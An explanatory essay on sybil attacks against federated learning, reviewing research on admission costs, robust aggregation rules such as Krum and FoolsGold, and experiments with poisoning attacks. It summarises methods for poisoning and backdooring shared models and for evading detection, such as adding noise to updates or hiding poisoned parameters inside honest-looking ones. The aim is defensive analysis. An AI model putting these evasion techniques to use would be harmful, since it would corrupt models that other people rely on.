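# Admission Costs Against Sybil Attacks in Federated Learning

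## What is a sybil in federated learning, and what does an attacker gain from one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result (an update) to a server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. A client can be a phone, a hospital or a company's computer. The operator runs the server and decides which clients take part. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading what their owners type or photograph. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that reach millions of devices and train features such as next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard.

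A sybil is one of several client identities that a single party secretly controls. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. An attacker with a hundred sybils looks to the server like a hundred participants, and standard federated learning gives it the influence of a hundred.

### One training round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard procedure, Federated Averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients makes one or more training passes over its own data, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce errors, and sends the new parameters back. The server averages them, and the next round starts from that average.

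*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked in Google's system for Android phones. A phone checks in only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server selects a few hundred phones from the perhaps tens of thousands that check in during a time window. It ignores those that report too late and abandons the round if too few report.

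The average is a weighted one:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. Daly and colleagues still count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

An attacker can gain weight in this formula by declaring more examples or by adding sybils. Suppose ten honest clients have 100 examples each. One sybil that declares 1,000 examples takes half the total weight, and so do ten sybils that declare 100 each. More generally, if there are $h$ honest clients and $s$ sybils, and each sybil declares $c$ times as many examples as an honest client, the attacker's share of the total weight is $cs/(cs+h)$.

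The server cannot reliably check $c$, because the data never leaves the client. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls lying about it a "weight attack". A client with very little data can claim a normal amount, or a client with a normal amount can claim far more. This does damage even if the client is otherwise honest. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained with 100 clients, ten per round, and had one client report three times its true amount of data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell by between 2.6 and 3.8 percent depending on the training algorithm. Their remedy estimates the true amount from the update and some extra quantities that the client computes. It worked against a client that misstated its count,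 but they did not test it against one that also forges the extra quantities.

A simpler remedy is to ignore the declared counts. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) takes a plain average because reported sample counts are hard to verify. This removes $c$ from the attacker's share and leaves $s/(s+h)$, which depends only on how many identities each side has.

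The server is no better able to check $s$. FedAvg does not take into account who sent an update. McMahan and colleagues present this as a privacy advantage because clients could send updates without identifying information, even over Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. But it also means that nothing in the averaging step prevents one sender from being counted many times. In many online systems, an identity is only a cryptographic key, and generating a new one is practically free.

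Google and others add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates in a round. This protects participants' privacy from the operator but also prevents the operator from inspecting individual updates for signs of an attack.

The effect of a given number of sybils depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. A cross-silo federation typically joins 2 to 100 known institutions, such as hospitals or banks, most of which take part in every round. A cross-device federation draws on consumer devices, in principle up to ten billion. Its server keeps no client identifiers and selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one device will probably take part only once. Because a single malicious client may have an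 enormous effect among hospitals but an insignificant one among phones, sybils matter most to an attacker in the cross-device case, where the operator also knows least about who its clients are.

Random selection does not protect the operator much. If a tenth of the identities that check in are sybils, then on average a tenth of the participants in each round will be sybils. Their share of a round may be somewhat larger than their share of registered devices, because an honest phone is available only while it is idle and charging, but software that imitates a phone can claim to be idle and charging all day.

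### What attackers use sybils for

The best-studied use of sybils is poisoning, which means sending updates, or training on data, chosen to damage or steer the shared model. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse overall, while targeted poisoning aims to change its behavior on a small class of inputs without affecting the rest, so that nobody notices. A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. Afterwards, anyone who puts the mark on a picture of a green car can make the model classify it as a bird.

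*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) lists sybil attacks as a third type of attack, alongside data poisoning and update poisoning. It seems more useful to think of sybils as a multiplier for the other two. The paper reports that the success of data poisoning rises in proportion to the number of malicious clients, so the attack takes more resources in a large federation. Sybils let an attacker add malicious clients without recruiting or hacking anyone.

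Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how few sybils an attack can take. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey, credits them with introducing the sybil attack to federated learning. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one digit. Then they added sybils whose data consisted of images of 1s labeled as 7s. Training ran for 3,000 rounds, and each client used 50 random examples per round.

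| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the final model reads as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two sybils among twelve clients were enough to stop the model from recognizing the digit 1, while accuracy on the other digits fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The set-up favored the attacker, though, because only one honest client held any 1s and the sybils outnumbered it two to one. If thousands of clients had held 1s, two sybils would have achieved very little. The experiment supports only the claim that an attacker has to outweigh the honest clients whose data contradicts the attack. For a rare word or an unusual diagnosis, there may be few such clients even in a large federation.

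Fung and colleagues also note that an attacker can inflate the sample count used to weight its updates by generating more data or copying its dataset. Even if an operator could count a client's examples, it would find as many as the client declared.

Their later paper gives a wider map of what sybils can do. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, sort the attacker's aims by target:

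- the quality of the model, through targeted or untargeted poisoning;
- the privacy of honest clients, by reconstructing their training data or by working out whether a particular record was in it;
- the model itself, by free-riding, that is, collecting the trained model without contributing anything useful;
- the system's resources, by wasting training time, bandwidth or computation.

Fung and colleagues describe the attacker's methods along three further dimensions. The first is the source of the sybils' updates: "clones" all train on the same data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" send synthetic updates that aren't based on any data. The second is coordination, which ranges from none, through occasional synchronization (a "swarm"), to synchronization in every round ("puppets"). The third is whether sybils stay in the federation and build up a record or keep leaving and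 rejoining so that the server cannot connect their activity across sessions. Fung and colleagues found no published attack of the leave-and-rejoin kind. This gap matters because leaving and rejoining is a natural way around any defense that relies on a client's history, provided that joining takes few resources.

They introduced one of the resource attacks, training inflation. Many training jobs stop when the updates become small or when the error on held-out data no longer improves. In their experiment, five sybils joined ten honest clients on MNIST and kept disturbing the model, so the stopping condition was never met and every client kept computing. An operator would probably notice that. In two subtler versions, the attacker controls when the model converges by having the sybils end the disturbance, either by sending negligible updates or by slowly shrinking them. A fixed limit on the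 number of rounds would presumably contain the waste, but it may leave the operator with a bad model.

Having many identities helps an attacker with only some of these aims. A free-rider needs just one, since every client receives the model. Fung and colleagues argue that extra sybils bring more influence but no more information, because they all see the same snapshot of the shared model. That seems right as long as the number of honest clients in a round stays the same. But if the server selects a fixed number of clients, each selected sybil displaces an honest one. An attacker who takes part in consecutive rounds can then observe the total change in the model and subtract its own updates, leaving the sum of fewer honest clients' updates.

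Fung and colleagues assume throughout that checks on accounts or devices either do not exist or do not stop the attacker. They mention CAPTCHAs and device-specific cryptographic keys as ways to prevent sybils, but set them aside to study defenses inside the learning algorithm. One such defense is their own FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their results show what sybils are worth to an attacker when identities are free, and are of little help in judging a system where identities are not free.

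### Why identities are hard to ration

The classic argument about whether identities must be free predates federated learning. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research considers a computer that knows other computers only through the messages they send. He calls the parties behind the messages entities and the names they present identities, and asks how the computer could tell that two identities belong to two different entities.

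If no trusted authority vouches for two identities, a computer can get direct evidence that they are distinct only by having them do something together that one entity could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of three scarce resources. To test communication capacity, the computer can demand replies within a short time. To test storage, it can make each identity store a large amount of incompressible data and later ask for excerpts. To test computation, it can set each identity a puzzle: given a random value $y$, find $x$ and $z$ such that a hash function (a scrambling function with unpredictable output) applied to $x$, $y$ and $z$ in sequence gives a result ending in $n$ zero bits. The expected work doubles with each additional bit, and checking an answer takes a single hash.

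He then proves four short results about the limits of such tests.

1. An entity with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system accepts can present $\rho$ identities.
2. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, one entity can present any number of identities, because it can pass a test, free its resources and use them again for the next.
3. If the system admits newcomers whenever $q$ accepted identities vouch for them, then attackers who can obtain $q$ identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
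4. If the parties doing the vouching do not coordinate the timing of their tests, an attacker with the resources for one identity can show a different one to each group of $q$ vouchers, and the system will accept them all.

Storage is a partial exception to the second result, since the examiner can keep asking for new excerpts indefinitely, but honest participants must then give up most of their disk space for as long as the testing continues. Douceur concludes that the conditions for a successful test (nearly equal resources, simultaneous testing, fewer attackers than vouchers) are unrealistic in large systems, and that only a central authority can reliably prevent sybils. He adds that many systems depend on such an authority implicitly. A system that identifies machines by internet address relies on the bodies that allocate addresses, and one that uses keys embedded in hardware relies on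 the company behind the hardware.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator, but a federation has one. Where the operator admits every client itself, the two results about vouching matter little. The first two results still apply fully. In a federation of phones, the weakest participant is an old handset, so $\rho$ could be very large for an attacker with rented servers. A test that clients take once, at registration, is not simultaneous, so an attacker can pass it again and again. Training rounds are a natural occasion for simultaneous tests, because all the selected clients are working at the same time.

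Having a central operator does not solve the problem either, because an operator can act as an identity authority only if it can tell applicants apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reads Douceur as showing that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate sybils completely, but remarks that he gives no method for ensuring one identity per entity. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale, and revoke lost or stolen identities.

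### Admission costs

Without a perfect authority to verify identities, an operator can try to make each extra identity harder to obtain. The admission cost is what it takes to get one more identity accepted, in money, computation, hardware, paperwork or risk. Costs of the same nominal size can affect an attacker quite differently, depending on three things.

The first is when the cost is charged. If an identity costs $c$ once, then $s$ sybils cost $sc$ however long they stay. If an identity costs $c$ for every round in which it offers to participate, $s$ sybils cost $scT$ over $T$ rounds, and $T$ may run into the thousands. Honest clients face the same charge, so a hospital that joins every round would incur it $T$ times and a phone that joins once would incur it once. It also matters whether the charge applies to every identity that offers to participate or only to those the server selects.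 With millions of devices and a few hundred places per round, charging only selected identities lets an attacker keep many sybils waiting at no cost.

An admission cost can be spent or refundable. A client cannot recover computation it has done, but a well-behaved client gets its deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. A deposit costs an attacker more than that only if someone detects the attack and has the power to keep the money.

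An admission cost can work as a price or as a quota. Under a price, an attacker with twice the budget gets twice the identities, as in Douceur's resource tests. Under a quota, each person, institution or device gets a fixed number of identities, usually one, and money helps only if the attacker can use it to buy, borrow or forge another of these. In practice the distinction blurs, since a limit of one identity per phone is a quota on phones but works as a price for an attacker who can buy more of them.

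Four mechanisms for imposing such costs recur in the literature. Proof of work requires a client to solve a computational puzzle of the kind Douceur described before the server accepts its identity or update. Stake requires a client to lock up a deposit, which it forfeits if the system judges its behavior harmful. In vetted enrollment, an authority called an issuer checks applicants and signs a credential for each one it approves. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, an attacker can create any number of keys and accounts, but a registry rejects those that lack authorization. Attested device identity relies on remote attestation, a signed statement about which device or software is running, with the signature rooted in a hardware key. Bonawitz and colleagues adopted Android's version because they wanted phones to take part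 anonymously and so could not ask users who they were.

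## Can a better aggregation rule make identity checks unnecessary?

Admission costs also burden honest clients, so an operator would rather do without them. It could instead let anyone in and replace FedAvg's weighted average with an aggregation rule that harmful updates cannot easily sway. Several such rules work well against a minority of crude attackers. None is reliable once sybils make up half of the clients, and a fairly simple argument suggests that no rule of this kind could be. Getting around that argument requires trusted data, someone to choose between several models, or sybils that resemble one another closely enough to be detected.

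### How the rules work

The rules below are content-based defenses, which evaluate updates by their values or history, regardless of who sent them. They all need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the highest fraction $\beta$ of those values and the lowest fraction $\beta$, then averages the rest. Norm clipping averages whole updates, but first scales down those with a large norm (their length as vectors), for instance to the median norm of the round's updates, so that no client gains influence by sending huge numbers.

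Suppose five honest clients send the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and every sybil sends −5. When the number of updates is even, the median in the table is the lower of the two middle values.

| Sybils | Share of clients | Plain average | Median | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.71 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 44% | −1.67 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
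| 5 | 50% | −2.00 | −5.0 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 55% | −2.27 | −5.0 | −2.27 |

While sybils are a minority of the clients, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values, however extreme the sybils' values are. Once they make up half, the median moves to the value they chose. Clipping updates to the median length fails more gradually, because each sybil shifts the average about as much as an honest client does. Once sybils are a majority, the median length is the length of a sybil's update, so clipping no longer limits their updates.

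The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which a rule's guarantee fails. It is one half for the median and $\beta$ for the trimmed mean, where $\beta$ must be below one half so that some values are left to average.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The server receives $n$ updates and assumes that at most $f$ of them are malicious. It gives each update $w_k$ the score

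$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert w_k - w_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $w_k$. The update with the lowest score becomes the new model. A variant, Multi-Krum, removes the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the others.

Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$ so that each update's score includes its distances to at least $f+1$ neighbors. At most $f-1$ of a malicious update's neighbors can also be malicious, so at least two honest updates count toward its score, and Krum can select it only if it is close to them. The condition puts Krum's breakdown point just under one half, though Fung and colleagues give a lower limit, 33 percent, for Multi-Krum.

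These guarantees help less if honest clients have very different data, because a value can lie within the honest range and still be far from what the model needs, especially if only one honest client has the relevant data. Fung and colleagues added up to nine sybils to their digit experiment, which had ten honest clients, one per digit. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all failed as the number of sybils grew, even though the sybils remained a minority. Multi-Krum did especially badly, although it was given the exact number of sybils. The honest updates differed more from one another than the sybils' updates did, so it removed honest clients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), also lists differences between clients' data among the things that undermine robust aggregation.

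FoolsGold, the defense that Fung and colleagues proposed, turns this difference to its advantage. It assumes that sybils pursuing a common goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, since the sum shows the client's aim more clearly than any single update.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the sums of every pair of clients. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
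3. If a client resembles another whose highest similarity to anyone exceeds its own, the server reduces the similarity it holds against the first client. This "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. It gives each client a weight $\alpha$ equal to one minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It replaces each $\alpha$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\kappa$ is a setting that is normally 1.

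With $\kappa = 1$, the last step turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any weight above about 0.62 into 1. Without this step, each sybil would keep a little weight, and an attacker could make up for that by adding more sybils. When Fung and colleagues tested 990 sybils against 10 honest clients, FoolsGold stopped the attack, but a version without the last step did not.

FoolsGold has no breakdown point in the usual sense. It doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, and more sybils make the resemblance between their updates easier to detect. It is weakest against a single attacker, whose updates resemble no one else's. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum set to $f = 1$, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time.

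### Why half the clients is a natural limit

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fail at around one half, which raises the question whether a cleverer formula could do better. An argument from indistinguishability says that it could not, as long as five premises hold:

- The rule treats clients alike. If two clients swapped everything they send, the resulting model would be the same.
- The server has no outside information. It knows only what the clients send.
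- There are at least as many sybils as honest clients.
- The sybils train sincerely. They follow the normal procedure, but on different data, which real clients could also have had.
- The rule has to return a single model.

In one hypothetical federation, a keyboard app learns to predict the next word, and an attacker wants it to suggest soda brand B. Ten real people often type the name of brand A, and the attacker runs ten sybils that train on similar messages about brand B. In a second federation, the brand B clients are real people and the brand A clients are sybils. The server receives the same twenty updates in both cases. Since it has no other information and treats clients alike, it has to produce the same model.

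Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the models that the first and second groups would each train alone, and let $d$ be the distance between them. Any single model is at least $d/2$ from one of the two. The rule therefore makes an error of at least $d/2$ in one of the federations, and the operator cannot know whether theirs is that federation.

Collecting updates over more rounds does not help, because the sybils can actually train in every round and build histories that look as genuine as those of honest clients. More sybils make the problem worse. With thirty, the attacker can imitate three rival groups, leaving the server with four groups of ten and no better reason to trust one than another.

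This argument concerns the worst case, so a rule could still be right in the federations that actually occur. FoolsGold can identify the honest clients even when sybils outnumber them, if the sybils are more alike than the honest clients. But it would also suppress real clients who are unusually alike, such as people who write in the same dialect. Something similar happened in an experiment by Fung and colleagues on network intrusion records, where FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client for colluding with the only attacker.

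Sincere training is also the assumption that requires the most work from the attacker, who needs as many datasets as there are honest clients, with as much variation among them. An attacker could probably generate such text for a keyboard model with little effort, but convincing patient records for ten hospitals would take more.

### A test on hospital records

Rodrigo Tertulino and colleagues tested all of these rules against growing numbers of sybils in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They mainly propose a credential check that keeps sybils out altogether, but their comparison of aggregation rules is useful on its own.

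They used MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, to train a small neural network to predict whether a patient dies in the hospital. The data covered 546,028 admissions, of which 2.16 percent ended in death. They divided these among ten simulated hospitals of very unequal size, with death rates from 0.11 to 10.5 percent. Training ran for 50 rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils joined from round 10, making up 17, 33, 50 or 60 percent of the clients. Each sybil claimed to have as many records as the average honest hospital. Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers, so they were given the true number or the closest value their formulas allow. The median needs no such estimate.

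The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.874 for plain averaging and 0.889 for FoolsGold.

The experiment closest to the indistinguishability argument used label-flipping sybils. Each sybil trained normally on 5,000 real records whose death and survival labels had been swapped.

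| Rule | AUC with 5 sybils (33%) | AUC with 10 sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

With sybils at 33 percent, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum lost almost no performance. At 50 percent, they produced models much worse than guessing. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model trained with the median rated the survivor as the higher risk in about four out of five pairs. All three rules did somewhat worse than plain averaging, which still gives the honest hospitals their share of the weight. A rule that discards outliers will discard the honest clients if the sybils agree with one another more closely than the honest clients do. Norm clipping hardly helped at either level, because the sybils' updates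 were of normal length.

FoolsGold passed this test because the label-flipping sybils all had the same inverted goal, which made their updates similar. It gave the sybils less than 4 percent of the weight in every round.

A second set of experiments used cruder sybils that sent random numbers. When they all sent the same numbers, FoolsGold again worked at every sybil share, with an AUC of 0.888 even at 60 percent. Tertulino and colleagues then had each sybil add its own noise to the shared numbers. With five sybils and noise as large as the shared numbers, FoolsGold's AUC fell to 0.464. The sybils' updates were now less alike than the honest hospitals' updates, which all reflect the same medical patterns. FoolsGold therefore reduced the hospitals' weight, and the sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26.

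Different amounts of noise defeat different rules. The next table is for ten sybils, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the shared part. The expected similarity between two sybils is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$.

| $\sigma$ | Similarity | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
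| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | fails |

Krum fails only if the sybils submit identical updates, because even a little noise spreads those updates farther apart than the honest hospitals' are. FoolsGold fails only when the sybils' updates contain a lot of noise. No single noise level defeats all three rules, but an attacker who knows which rule the operator uses can pick a level that works. Keeping the rule secret might help for a while. But if identities are free, the attacker can register extra sybils to test attacks and watch how the shared model responds.

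The study's ten "hospitals" all come from the records of a single hospital system, and most conditions were run only three to five times. With so few runs, small differences between rules mean little, although the collapses are far too large to be noise. The study tested simple attacks that tried to make the model worse in general, but not backdoors or updates optimized against a particular rule, so it probably understates how weak the rules are.

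The figure of 0.464, however, applies to a simplified version of FoolsGold. Tertulino and colleagues left out an optional part that compares clients only on the parameters that matter most to the model's output. Fung and colleagues designed it to deal with sybils that disguise themselves by adding noise. Including it might not have changed the result, since sybils that send random numbers have no specific goal that adding noise to important parameters would disrupt.

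### Attacks by a minority

Recent attacks show that an aggregation rule can be unsafe even below its breakdown point, the fraction of malicious clients above which its guarantee no longer holds.

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen existing attacks. The attacker picks a small part of the neural network that has a large effect on its output (the "pill") and applies a known attack to those parameters only. The attacker then inserts the poisoned parameters into an estimate of an honest update and adjusts the sizes of the two parts until the whole resembles an honest update in direction and distance. Because most of the update is harmless, rules that compare whole updates have difficulty detecting it.

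In one experiment on classifying small pictures of clothing, 10 of 50 clients were malicious and used a known attack designed against the trimmed mean. Adding the pill to this attack raised the error rate from 0.139 to 0.638 under Multi-Krum and from 0.174 to 0.453 under the median, but only from 0.179 to 0.219 under the trimmed mean. Without any attack, these rules had error rates between 0.105 and 0.123. Malicious clients therefore did serious damage with only a fifth of the total, even under rules whose guarantees extend to nearly half.

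One likely reason is that a guarantee for each round ensures little over thousands of rounds. In the example with five honest clients, four sybils could move the median from 1.0 to 0.8. Doing that once is harmless, but an attacker who shifts the median in the same direction every round may end up with a very different model.

Disguising an attack with the pill also weakens it. Against plain averaging, flipping the sign of every parameter gave an error rate of 0.943, while the disguised version gave only 0.667. Some rules also limited the damage better than others. On CIFAR-10, DnC, which looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most, let the error rate rise from 0.44 to at most 0.54 when the clients had similar data.

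Two years earlier, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, had attacked a newer generation of rules, which other researchers had designed after earlier ones, Krum among them, fell to stronger attacks. Their method also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The attacker starts from a poisoned update $g^p$ and moves it toward a typical honest update $g^b$:

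$$g^c = g^p + \gamma\,(g^b - g^p)$$

In the version for an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule, $\gamma$ must keep $g^c$ no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Its distance from the other updates then gives no reason to filter it out. The attacker doesn't need to see other clients' updates, because it can estimate honest ones by training on its own clean data. The more honest clients' updates differ, the more harm the attacker can do while staying within this limit.

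These attacks work just as well for compromised clients and insiders as for sybils, so an identity check cannot replace a robust aggregation rule either. But it can keep the malicious share low, which still matters below the breakdown point. When Guo and colleagues halved the malicious share to 10 percent, the average increase in the error rate from adding the pill fell from 0.274 to 0.144.

### Giving the server trusted data

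The premise that the server knows only what the clients send is the easiest to drop in principle. An operator with even a small set of trusted examples can tell the two keyboard federations apart.

Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced FLTrust in 2021. In each round, the server trains the current model on its own clean examples to obtain a reference update $g_0$. The trust score of a client's update $g_i$ is the cosine similarity between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if that is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. An update that points away from $g_0$ gets zero weight, no matter how many sybils send it. Cao and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 trusted examples were enough to preserve accuracy when 40 to 60 percent of clients were malicious, including under attacks designed against FLTrust.

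Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in 2019, tests updates more directly. The server scores an update $u$ by how much it would reduce the model's error on a small sample of data, minus a penalty for its size:

$$f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $f_r$ is the error on the sample, $w$ the current model, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $\rho$ the strength of the penalty. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the others. The method needs only one honest client, but $b$ has to be at least the number of malicious ones. An operator who cannot count sybils could set $b$ very high, but the server would then discard most honest updates.

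FLTrust is vulnerable to better-disguised attacks, because an update that is mostly honest points in roughly the same direction as the reference and so gets a good trust score. In Guo and colleagues' clothing experiment, with 20 percent malicious clients, adding the pill to the attack on the trimmed mean raised FLTrust's error rate from 0.109 to 0.576. On CIFAR-10 the error rate rose from 0.50 to 0.87, close to the 0.90 expected from guessing among the ten classes. FLTrust did much better with only 10 percent malicious clients, where its error rate on the clothing pictures never exceeded 0.148.

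The larger difficulty is getting the data. Tertulino and colleagues point out that for hospitals, the server would have to hold representative clinical records, which federation is meant to avoid. A keyboard company can ask employees or volunteers for text, and an operator whose task resembles a public dataset can use that. But the server also uses the sample to judge what is normal, so if the sample contains no messages in a rare language, an honest client whose user writes in that language may score no better than a sybil. Testing on ordinary pictures also does not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a trigger the operator has never seen.

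### Returning several models

Another option is to let the rule return more than one model. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant study learning when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good and the rest is arbitrary, even when $\alpha$ is well below one half. A single reliable answer is then impossible, for the reason given above, but they show that an algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. In the keyboard example, the list would contain one model that suggests brand A and one that suggests brand B.

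The list must have at least about $1/\alpha$ entries, since an attacker with enough sybils can imitate that many groups. With $h$ honest clients and $s$ sybils, $1/\alpha$ equals $1 + s/h$. If there are ten honest clients, ten sybils require a list of two models, and the 990 sybils in the FoolsGold test would require a hundred. An attacker who can create identities for free can therefore make the required list as long as they want.

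Somebody then has to choose a model from the list. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant consider using a small amount of trusted data to do this. This is a milder form of the requirement in FLTrust and Zeno, because choosing between finished models takes far fewer examples than training one. A federation could instead let every client choose. A hospital, for example, can trust its own records, so it could test each model on them and keep the one that works best.

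That seems workable for a few institutions and a short list. A phone would have to download and test every candidate, and a new user has no data to test them on. Local tests on ordinary data would also miss a backdoor. The theory covers only convex problems, which do not include training a neural network, and it assumes that the good data come from one distribution. Honest clients with very different data may not form a group that the algorithm can find.

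### Comparing clients over time

FoolsGold keeps the premises about the server and the single model, but relies on the attacker violating the premise of sincere and varied training. Its safety therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to make sybils look different from one another.

Fung and colleagues themselves tested several ways to hide sybils from FoolsGold. When they varied the sybils' data across 25 combinations, from clients that each held a single class to clients that all held a random sample of every class, the attack succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases. Manipulating the updates directly worked better. Two sybils can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different without changing their sum. This defeated FoolsGold when it compared all parameters, but failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important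 10 percent or fewer. Comparing as few as 1 percent made honest clients look like colluders and lowered accuracy.

A more patient attack still evaded FoolsGold. The sybils compute how similar their updates are to each other and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is below a threshold. In a test with two sybils on handwritten digits, FoolsGold caught them if the threshold was above 0.27. Below that, they escaped detection but could attack only some of the time. Sybils that send poison in a quarter of the rounds need four identities to match the influence of one honest client. FoolsGold therefore raises the number of sybils an attack needs, but this is a real obstacle only if each sybil costs something.

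Comparing histories also requires clients to take part repeatedly. Hospitals that join every round do, but phones that take part only once leave no history to compare. Sybils that have a history can discard it by leaving and rejoining as new clients. FLDetector has the same limitations because it compares each client's update with a prediction based on that client's earlier updates. Yang and colleagues attacked FLDetector along with other defenses, and the attacks of Guo and colleagues raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

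*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to networks without a central server, where each participant averages its model with its neighbors' models. A participant may have only one sybil among its neighbors, which leaves it no similar model to compare the sybil's with. The paper's algorithm, SybilWall, therefore has participants pass on signed summaries of the models they have received. Each round, a participant sends every neighbor its own summary and one from someone else, usually someone nearby in the network. Each participant compares all the summaries it has collected but averages only the models of its direct neighbors.

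Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants on four image datasets, and compared it with FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and plain averaging on one of them. Only SybilWall was among the best methods in every scenario, and attacks tended to succeed less when there were more sybils. It did not stop backdoors, whose success kept rising slowly during training, so they suggest ending the training before the backdoor takes hold. Adding a median step made attacks even less successful but reduced accuracy. As with FoolsGold, a lone attacker gets past SybilWall, and noise on unimportant parameters could disguise the sybils.

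SybilWall's assumptions are perhaps more informative than its results. It assumes that creating more sybils does not give an attacker more computing power, so the attacker cannot train a separate model for each one. This is Douceur's idea that computation is scarce, but SybilWall does not test whether it is true. Werthenbach and Pouwelse name click farms, which have plenty of computing power, as an exception. SybilWall also assumes that every participant has at least one honest neighbor. They suggest that an invitation-only network with accountability, which would be a form of identity check, might ensure this.

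SybilWall also drops the premise that the rule treats everyone alike. Each participant knows that its own model is honest, so it leaves that model out of the comparison and always gives it full weight. An operator could do something similar by vetting a small group of clients and using their updates as the reference in place of FLTrust's dataset. It would then check a few dozen identities instead of millions, and no private data would need to move to the server. But the group would need to cover the whole range of honest data, because clients unlike anyone in it would be as hard to tell from sybils as before.

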